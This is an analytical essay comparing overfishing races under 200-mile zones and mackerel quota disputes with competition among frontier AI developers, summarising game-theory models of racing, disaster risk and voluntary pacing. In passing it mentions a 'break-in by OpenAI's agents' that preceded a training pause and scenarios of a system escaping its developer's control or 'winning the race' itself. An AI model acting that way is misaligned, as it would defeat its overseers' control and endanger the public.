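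Britain, Canada and Norway introduced 200-mile fishing limits in January 1977, and the United States followed in March. American opposition to such limits had faded as Soviet and Japanese trawlers fished heavily off the American coast. Each new limit also drove foreign boats toward coasts that were still open, which gave the remaining governments another reason to set their own.

Governments began negotiating a general treaty in 1973 and in December 1982 signed the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which recognizes an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles. The coastal state controls fishing and minerals there, but ships of every country may still pass through, which made the zones easier for naval powers to accept. The convention took effect only in 1994, when many of the zones were already 17 years old, so it mostly confirmed what coastal states had taken for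 themselves. The United States has never joined the convention but claims a zone anyway.

By the usual estimates, about 90 percent of the world's sea catch or somewhat more comes from inside these zones, because most fish live in the rich, shallow water near land. Governments can therefore now close the waters that supply most of the catch to fishing. The convention requires coastal states to prevent overfishing but lets them set their own catch limits.

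### Why northern cod collapsed inside Canada's zone

Foreign trawlers took most of the northern cod caught off Newfoundland and Labrador in the 1960s. The catch peaked that decade at about 800,000 tonnes a year, then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada's new 200-mile zone gave it control of nearly the whole stock, except at the edges of the Grand Banks, a shallow fishing ground that extends slightly beyond the zone.

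Officials expected the cod to recover and Canadians to benefit. Federal and provincial governments helped pay for new boats and processing plants, and thousands of people took up fishing. A domestic fleet replaced much of the foreign one. Canada limited the total catch, and from the early 1980s the large trawler companies had individual shares of it. But the limits were too high, partly because scientists had overestimated the stock. When scientists advised cutting the limit by about half for 1989, ministers made a much smaller cut to protect jobs. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put roughly 30,000 people out of work.

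*Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* attributes the collapse to decades of overfishing and a long period of cold surface water. These two causes are hard to separate. According to *Forecasting the Major Influences of Predation and Environment on Cod Recovery*, other Atlantic cod stocks collapsed at almost the same time, which could mean that cold water was an important cause. But Canada managed several of those stocks in much the same way, so shared mistakes could also explain the timing. Foreign fleets had also done much of the early damage. The evidence does not support blaming Canada's new boats alone, but it shows that excluding foreign fleets was not enough to save the fish.

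Closing the fishery did not bring a quick recovery. *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries* cites government estimates that the stock grew from 9,800 tonnes in 1995 to 481,300 in 2016. In 2019 the weight of fish old enough to spawn was still 48 percent of the limit below which Canadian scientists considered the stock severely depleted. They later lowered that limit, and in 2024 the government reopened a small commercial fishery.

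### The hole in the Bering Sea

The American and Russian zones in the Bering Sea surround a patch of high seas called the Donut Hole. It covers about 50,000 square miles, according to ArcticToday's *Negotiators reach deal to ban commercial fishing in international Arctic waters*. Before 1990, boats from China, Japan, Poland and South Korea fished it heavily for pollock, a white fish common in frozen fish products. Their catch fell from well over a million tonnes in 1989 to about 10,000 in 1992.

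The governments suspended fishing only after that. In June 1994 they began signing the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), which took effect in December 1995. It needed ratification by at least four countries, including Russia and the United States. The member countries meet every year to set a catch limit. If they cannot agree and the pollock in the surrounding basin weigh less than 1.67 million tonnes, the limit is zero and the fishery stays closed.

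A closure was easier to agree on in 1992 than in 1989. In 1989 it would have meant giving up more than a million tonnes of pollock a year, and any smaller catch would have required the fishing countries to agree on shares. By 1992 they had very little left to give up, and a full closure left no catch to divide. The United States and Russia also controlled the surrounding waters, which gave them some influence over fleets that wanted access. The convention has stopped the fishing, but it came too late to preserve the fishery. NOAA Fisheries' *Annual Conference of the Parties* lists restoring the pollock to their maximum sustainable yield among the convention's aims, but the stock has never recovered enough for fishing to resume.

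Governments acted sooner in the central Arctic Ocean, where melting ice was opening new water to boats. In July 2015 the United States, Russia, Canada, Norway and Denmark promised to keep their fishing vessels out of a 1.1-million-square-mile area, according to Anchorage Daily News' *5 nations sign declaration to protect Arctic donut hole from unregulated fishing* (2015). A binding agreement that also includes China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union took effect in 2021 and bans commercial fishing there for at least 16 years. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* calls this a rare example of precaution in fisheries. Nobody had a fishery there to lose, and American oil companies had similarly found it easier to form units on federal land before they knew whose leases held oil.

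### Mackerel and the missing shares

Mackerel in the northeast Atlantic migrate through the zones of several countries. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments in the region on how much fish they can safely catch, reports that only 14 percent of the 2024 catch came from international waters outside those zones (*Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a*, 2025). Most of the overfishing is therefore by fleets whose governments have the legal power to stop it.

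The trouble grew when mackerel spread into new waters. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008. Iceland wanted a share that reflected the amount of fish in its zone, while countries that had fished mackerel for decades wanted past catches to count for more. Since 2010, the countries have not all agreed on a set of quotas. Each government sets its own, and ICES calculates that catches have exceeded the level it advised by an average of 39 percent. The table combines ICES figures with an estimate for 2026 from NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026).

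| Year | Scientific advice (tonnes) | Sum of national quotas (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2018** | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| **2020** | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| **2022** | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| **2024** | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| **2025** | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (forecast) | 31% |
| **2026** | 174,357 | – | about 400,000 (expected) | about 130% |

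The governments can agree on the total catch. In October 2024 all six coastal parties (the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland) agreed on 576,958 tonnes for 2025, the exact amount scientists had advised, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. But they had not agreed on how to divide it, and their separate quotas, together with Russia's, came to nearly a third more than the agreed total.

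In December 2025 four of the six agreed on shares. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives the United Kingdom 30.55 percent of the total, Norway 26.4, the Faroe Islands 12 and Iceland 10.5 through 2028. But they applied these shares to a total of 299,010 tonnes, although ICES had advised only 174,357. Their combined 79.45 percent came to about 237,600 tonnes, so the four could keep to their agreement and still catch 36 percent more than ICES had advised for everyone.

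The higher catch appears among ICES's alternative scenarios, with a 57 percent chance of leaving the spawning stock below its safe minimum in 2027, compared with 50 percent under the official advice. PelAC's *MIRIA Statement* (2026), from an EU advisory council on open-water fish, attributes the gap between the higher catch and the advised one to a late change in assumptions about young fish. The four governments could therefore claim some scientific support for the catch they preferred.

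The EU and Greenland got whatever remained. The EU fishing industry objected that the deal rewarded countries for setting inflated quotas in earlier years, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*. The complaint is reasonable because the prospect of such a reward encourages extra fishing, as it had in the Alaskan halibut fishery. But the industry prefers shares based on historical catches, which favour the EU. Further talks in March 2026 failed.

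Russia, which fishes mackerel mostly in international waters, set a 2026 quota of 67,548 tonnes. That was more than the four-party deal had left for the EU, Greenland and Russia together. The European Commission accused Russia of increasing its share to 22.5 percent of the total (The Brussels Times, *Russian overfishing triggers sweeping bans on mackerel vessels in EU, UK waters*). The quota was still smaller than Russia's 2024 catch of 84,526 tonnes. Russia and the four countries in the deal had all cut their catches much less than the scientific advice required.

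The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, responded by limiting Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel there. Russia objected. The measures took effect on August 28, 2026, and bar other members from refuelling Russian vessels that exceed the limit or taking fish from them at sea. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland can also refuse these vessels entry to port. By late August the EU had turned some away, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). American officials had similarly blocked shipments of hot oil.

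ICES doubled its mackerel catch advice for 2027 to about 352,900 tonnes because the spawning stock had risen back above its safe minimum (Jonassen, 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). Mackerel have therefore not collapsed, although the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, told NewsIreland.EU that the stock had fallen by 72 percent since 2016. In October 2026 the six coastal parties accepted the new total but again failed to agree on how to divide it (Fishnews, *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*). In November the regional commission adopted the same total and set a limit of 1,765 tonnes for Russia, which voted against it (Fishnews, *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*).

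Hostile governments can share fish if they settled long ago how to divide them. Norway and Russia agreed on their 2027 quotas for the Barents Sea despite disputes over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). Norway received 88,973 of 180,336 tonnes of haddock, just under half (Fishnews, *Треска и не только*). The two countries have managed these stocks together for 50 years. Because there are only two main parties and the split is customary, they can argue mainly about the total catch. But stable shares do not guarantee plentiful fish, since the cod were only starting to recover from a recent decline.

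### What the high-seas agreements cover

The main treaty on stocks that cross the 200-mile line is the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, adopted after Canadian patrol boats seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, just outside Canada's zone that March. Under the agreement, in force since 2001, a country may fish a stock managed by a regional body only if it joins that body or follows its rules. Inspectors from one member country may also board another's vessels on the high seas. Russia, Norway, Iceland, the United Kingdom and the EU are all members, so they must cooperate over mackerel, but the agreement contains no formula for dividing the catch.

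The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies took effect in September 2025. It bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overexploited stocks without measures to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates. It does not cover most aid for building and fuelling boats, so Canada's spending after 1977 would probably have been legal while officials still believed the cod were recovering. The agreement will lapse after four years unless members adopt wider rules by then or decide to keep it.

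The high seas treaty, which took effect in January 2026, lets member countries create protected areas in international waters and requires them to assess the environmental effects of new activities there. Members must respect the powers of existing fisheries bodies, so they cannot use the treaty to set catch quotas for the stocks those bodies manage.

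## Does racing in AI have the same cause?

AI developers race for some of the same reasons that oil producers and fishers did. Each developer gains at its rivals' expense by moving faster, and bears only part of the harm that haste causes. But oil producers and fishers were depleting a shared stock, whereas AI developers may be competing for one large prize that goes to whoever gets there first, which economists call a winner-take-all contest. Governments slowed the older races partly by dividing the stock in advance, which would be harder to do with a prize for being first.

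| | Oil and fish | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What racing uses up** | Fish, oil and the pressure that lifts it | No stock of capability, but perhaps the time needed to make systems safe |
| **What the leader wins** | A bigger part of the stock, one fish or barrel at a time | A market lead, which may or may not last |
| **Whether rounds repeat** | Fishing seasons do, but an oil field empties once | Model releases do, but one of them might be decisive |
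| **Whether damage shows before it is final** | Usually, though often late | Smaller failures show, but the worst one might come without warning |
| **What a latecomer gets** | A smaller share | Anything from a smaller share to nothing |

The entries for AI are less certain, because they partly describe systems that nobody has built.

### How good is the contrast with overfishing?

According to act65, overfishing tends to correct itself because the reward for cheating shrinks as the fish run out. A lead in AI does not shrink with use and may even grow. That difference is real, but self-correction worked less well in fishing than the essay suggests. Governments closed the Donut Hole pollock and northern cod fisheries only after both had collapsed. Depletion often stopped the race by leaving few fish to catch, so the check that AI lacks was not dependable in fishing either.

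Repetition can also help, because a party that cheats in one round risks retaliation in the next. The essay argues that the most pessimistic accounts of AI leave only one round, since whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work, wins permanently. So far developers have released one model after another, and a company that fell behind could try again. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a developer who believes the coming round is the last. Repetition also wasn't enough to stop Alaska's halibut crews from racing year after year, because with thousands of boats, no crew could reward another for holding back.

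The essay overstates its remaining contrast, that "a collapsing fishery is something everyone can see" while a rival's lead or a hidden flaw in its model is largely invisible from outside. Canada overestimated its cod stocks, and there have been visible warnings from AI, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents that came before the company paused some of its training. The more important difference is what people can do after the damage appears. A government can close a fishery and wait for the fish to recover, as Canada's cod partly had by 2016. If a developer permanently lost control of a powerful system, people might be unable to undo the damage.

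The essay concludes that AI developers face a permanent prisoner's dilemma, but only if the winner can control what it has built. If racing makes loss of control likely, a developer may do worse by winning than by holding back along with the others. Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much racing increases that risk.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to finish. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one moves fast, it wins 90 percent of the time. Racing does not deplete the prize, but each lab that moves fast raises the probability of a disaster that would destroy it for both. These numbers are invented, as are the two sets of risks in the table.

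| | Disaster risk (lower-risk case) | Expected payoff (lower-risk case) | Disaster risk (higher-risk case) | Expected payoff (higher-risk case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both slow** | 10% | 45 each | 10% | 45 each |
| **One fast, one slow** | 20% | Fast 72, slow 8 | 60% | Fast 36, slow 4 |
| **Both fast** | 40% | 30 each | 80% | 10 each |

In the lower-risk case, a lone fast lab has an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster and a 90 percent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 72 instead of 45 against a slow rival and 30 instead of 8 against a fast one. Both labs therefore race and get 30 each, although both would get 45 if they held back. The two oil owners also left themselves worse off by racing, but the labs do so without depleting a resource.

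In the higher-risk case, a lab with a slow rival gets 45 by holding back and only 36 by racing. It is now stable for both labs to hold back, because neither gains by racing instead. But it is also stable for both to race, since a lab with a fast rival gets 10 by racing and 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and settle for rabbits if they doubt one another. With these numbers, a lab should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will. Assurance that its rival will hold back is therefore enough to keep a lab from racing, without a fine.

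One game changes into the other when a lone fast lab would raise the risk to 50 percent. If a disaster made each lab lose 100 as well as the prize, a risk of about 29 percent would be enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar switch in a more general model of two firms.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a simpler threshold. It compares a pause by both sides, which it treats as risk-free, with racing alone, which ends in either winning or disaster. If disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a lone racer loses on average once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). This threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk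 at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could hold.

This conclusion is premature for two reasons. First, overall estimates of the risk do not measure how much a lab's own speed adds to it, and a lab that expects its rivals to cause a disaster anyway cannot avoid it by pausing. Second, people may disagree about *k*. In the comments on the post, one reader points out that a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

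### More competitors, more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later models of an AI race build on it. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. A team's enmity, *e*, measures how much it minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

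If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with *n* teams is

risk = 1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down to zero. A larger μ also lowers it, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners gains a team less.

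Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts safety when a rival is close behind. The teams in this model make no agreements, and each chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do.

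*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger portion into speed, and the danger rises. Oil firms similarly found restraint harder on fields shared by many firms.

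They also find that once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

In the lower-risk example above, if a disaster makes each lab lose 100 on top of the prize, two racing labs each expect to lose 10. A lab that slows down alone expects to lose 12, and one that quits while the other keeps racing expects to lose 20. Racing is therefore the least bad choice for each lab while the other races, although each would expect to gain 35 if both were slow. An oil owner had a safer option, because he could leave a well undrilled if he expected to lose money on it. His neighbours might drain his oil, but they could not make him share their losses.

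*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method and calls these conditions the "suicide region". In its model, the winner gets a very large prize and latecomers get little, so the result is less relevant if latecomers can also do well.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AI. When there are few competitors, it can also lower the danger, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make a market with few competitors less safe. This means that policies that restrict resources are not interchangeable with policies that reduce the number of competitors.

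### Separating the prize from the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the labs' haste comes from competing for the prize and how much from ignoring the danger to others. He models three labs as they go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common rule that sets each lab's research pace at what is best for the three together.

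Many of the numbers behind this result are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and that their total computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes that safety knowledge builds up, so that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. In this model, racing does use up the time in which researchers could have learned to make AI safer.

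Two forces push each lab to go faster than the common rule would allow:

- **The contest for the prize.** An earlier finish improves a lab's odds at its rivals' expense. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one-third if all three are level.
- **The shared danger.** A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but each lab considers only its own loss. It therefore counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

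Gan combines these in what he calls a hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger for which a lab would accept another month of delay:

hurdle = *N r* + κ (*N* − 1) π.

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly rate at which a lab discounts later rewards. Two terms describe the contest: κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule the hurdle falls to *r*, because a delay that applies to every lab leaves their odds unchanged. The industry as a whole would therefore accept a delay that reduced the danger by only 0.25 percent a month.

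Gan then removes each force from the model to see how far the probability of catastrophe falls.

| | Speed improves the odds of the prize | Speed does not affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all the danger it adds** | 33% | 6% |

Removing both forces lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, the same result as the common rule. The contest's share of that 69-point drop depends on which force Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls to 12 percent, so the contest accounts for 63 points, or 91 percent of the drop. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

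The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds will take a given risk for a third of the reward, so the prize is three times as strong an incentive. The gap therefore has no true division between the two forces, and neither 91 nor 39 percent is the right figure for the contest. The split also depends on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it last. The average is 44 percent, so the shared danger accounts for the larger part.

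Gan does not discuss oil, but both forces had counterparts in oil fields. Acreage quotas removed much of the competition between neighbours, and unitizing a whole field also made one operator bear all the damage from rushing.

In Gan's model, complete openness would work much like a unit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would not win anyone the prize. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so each would have to weigh all the danger it added. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. Real openness would fall short of this because any delay before publication would restore part of the head start, labs could keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use the published findings to catch up.

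Requiring more safety work reduces risk less in the model, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise the share they devote to capability from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies volunteered for safety audits but accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI.

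Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab alone adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as if all three labs slowed down.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure real labs. Gan chose the 50 percent research share and then set the strength of the contest to make racing labs choose it, so the model cannot prove that the prize drives them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared danger are enough to push labs past that share without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

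The 69-month figure should also be treated with caution, because at that pace labs would spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on making models more capable, which is close to a halt. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would still be 47 percent. Gan's rule also serves the labs' joint interest and leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so it does not show what pace would be best for society.

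### Is the prize really winner-take-all?

People who think the leader will take everything usually expect AI to speed up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) list three advantages of being first. A company's users generate data that improve its models, which attracts more users. Its best models help its programmers build the next ones. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI system that has learned their habits.

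So far these advantages have not eliminated the competition. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were all prominent enough to sign the White House accord. The essay by act65, though pessimistic, notes that theft and the open release of models could keep a winner from staying ahead. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) questioned the idea of a finish line, according to CSET's *The case for slowing down AI*. She thinks reaching some milestone first does not decide who wins.

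A smaller advantage from being first would weaken the race considerably. In the lower-risk example, suppose a lone fast lab wins 55 percent of the time instead of 90. Against a slow rival, a lab then gets 44 by racing and 45 by holding back. Against a fast rival, it gets 30 by racing and 36 by holding back. Both labs would therefore choose to be slow, even without an agreement or regulator. In Gan's model, if a head start improved the odds half as much, racing labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability instead of 50, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

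Choi and colleagues model a market where a latecomer keeps a smaller share. Two companies decide whether to launch a possibly unsafe AI system now or test it and launch later. A company can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, and each learns something about its own system from the other's launch. When the danger is fairly low, both may launch too early because each fears losing customers. At a higher level of danger, each may wait for the other to go first and reveal the problems, even when both would earn more by launching at once. At a still higher level, neither launches early, which is also best for them jointly.

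An oil owner who waited for his neighbours to test a field risked losing oil to them in the meantime. An AI company that waits may learn from a competitor's release whether a type of system is safe, without having to test it itself. But this only helps if the competitor can withdraw an unsafe system before the harm becomes permanent, which may be possible with an unreliable chatbot but not with a system that escapes its developer's control.

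The number of surviving competitors is better evidence about the past than about the next few years, when AI may do much more of the research. If that lets a leader advance faster than others can copy it, the contest will be closer to winner-take-all. Developers may also race for a prize that does not exist because, as act65 points out, the people who decide whether to build need only believe the claims about it.

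### Does speed serve even the racer?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that even developers who care only about themselves gain from going fast. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions might play fiercely at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, but that would not make it a chess tournament. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. According to a summary of Grace (2023), *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, the AI itself could win the race.

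The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss agreements as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if moving faster brings an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that advocates of racing overestimate its benefits, and adds that when one party races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives examples of restraint. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, apparently without any explicit agreement, although Grace thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive. She expects even less pressure to build a technology that would harm its own makers. People need no treaty to avoid eating sand, because they can all see that it would do them no good.

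These examples weaken the claim that nobody can ever hold back from a valuable technology, but they do not show that racing is against an AI lab's interests. Grace is right about the higher-risk example when the rival is slow, because a lab would then lose 9 by racing. But if the rival is already fast, the lab gains 6 by racing too. In the lower-risk example, a lab gains by racing whether its rival is slow or fast, even though both labs end up worse off. She therefore has to show that a lab's own speed adds enough danger to outweigh its better chance of winning, not only that powerful AI is dangerous.

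Most East Texas producers who pumped fast judged their own interests correctly, so warnings about waste could not stop them without enforceable limits. Some AI developers may be misjudging theirs. If so, better evidence of the danger could slow them down, even though it would not have slowed the oil producers. But each developer would have to see that evidence before a disaster and believe that its rivals had seen it too.

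## Can AI developers slow down without being forced?

AI developers can slow down voluntarily, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each did so for weeks at a time. They paused mostly to fix their own safety and security problems, while rivals kept releasing new models. As of early December, the leading developers do not appear to have agreed on a common limit on their speed. Such an agreement could hold without a regulator, but only if the companies have enough to lose and can see what their rivals are building.

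### The case for voluntary restraint

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, just as the Yates oil field had only six firms when they agreed to limit output. AI developers also have a stronger reason for caution than small oil firms had, because a catastrophe could destroy even the smallest AI company.

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". He asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this approach encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence too, and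 that Anthropic's safety standards are too low to make up for it. Companies will also probably copy a testing practice, which slows them down little, more readily than a slowdown.

With so few companies, the others may be able to punish a cheater by shutting it out of future cooperation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary go-between that would arrange for labs to share data and computing power, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. A lab that avoided the fees would lose access to later deals. But sharing resources would also speed up AI, and Kapelko acknowledges that the scheme could backfire if too much of the safety research made models more capable.

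### When two rivals would hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down AI development without government intervention. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate below that maximum. Their progress sets a safety threshold, the highest capability that carries no risk of disaster.

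Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not immediately remove the risk, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

Each firm earns more as its own capability improves and less as its rival's does. If both improve equally, both earn more. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways the firms might behave:

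- **Racing.** Both firms always develop at full speed.
- **Pacing.** Firms that are level advance together along the safety threshold. A firm that falls behind catches up at full speed, and a leader waits for it unless waiting would cost too much.

Which of these patterns is stable depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold. If the hazard is constant, the two boundaries are

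lower boundary = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − *g*)α.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's development lowers the firm's profit at rate β.

For example, suppose α is 40 percent a year, β is 30 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The lower boundary is then 0.5 × 10, or 5 percent a year, and the upper boundary is 0.5 × 40, or 20 percent.

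| Hazard per year | Stable pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Only racing | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| **5% to 20%** | Racing or pacing | Both earn more by pacing, but slowing down alone does not pay if the rival always races |
| **Above 20%** | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival always races |

If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 8 percent. Pacing would then be stable at lower levels of danger, because the firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. For cases where the hazard rises as capability moves further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh substitute a constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable. In these cases, firms that care more about later profits are also more willing to pace.

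When the danger is low, both firms prefer to race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public could still suffer badly, because the model includes only the profits the firms would lose. Firms that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to slow down.

At intermediate levels of danger, the firms have to trust each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5 percent of its expected profit if it waits for a rival that then keeps racing, and even that is enough to make it race. Each firm can deter the other by threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, a leader may prefer to keep racing because the wait would be too long and too dangerous.

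### How secrecy weakens restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when firms can hide their newest models until release. If safety advances at half of full speed, and one firm races in secret for six months while its rival keeps pace with safety, the first firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up if the first firm stays at full speed.

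At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before release is short enough. In the example above, suppose the firms also discount later profits by 20 percent a year. Pacing can then survive a delay of about 2.4 years if the hazard is 10 percent, but only a little over five months if it is 6 percent. Secrecy makes no difference when the danger is so low that pacing fails anyway, or so high that firms would pace even without seeing each other's work.

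Outside evaluators could make it easier for AI companies to slow down by revealing a company's progress before it releases a model, but they could not make two rival companies slow down if both preferred to race.

The model has only two firms and no newcomers, and it assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. But companies can assign more staff to safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that staff time spent on safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, rose by 77 percent between January and September. Faster safety progress would make pacing easier to sustain. However, nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to say which of the three cases applies.

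### Pauses after the break-ins

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that expects its rivals to keep racing has good reason to make that change.

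In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. It said the leading labs would have to take part and prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the proposal was genuine.

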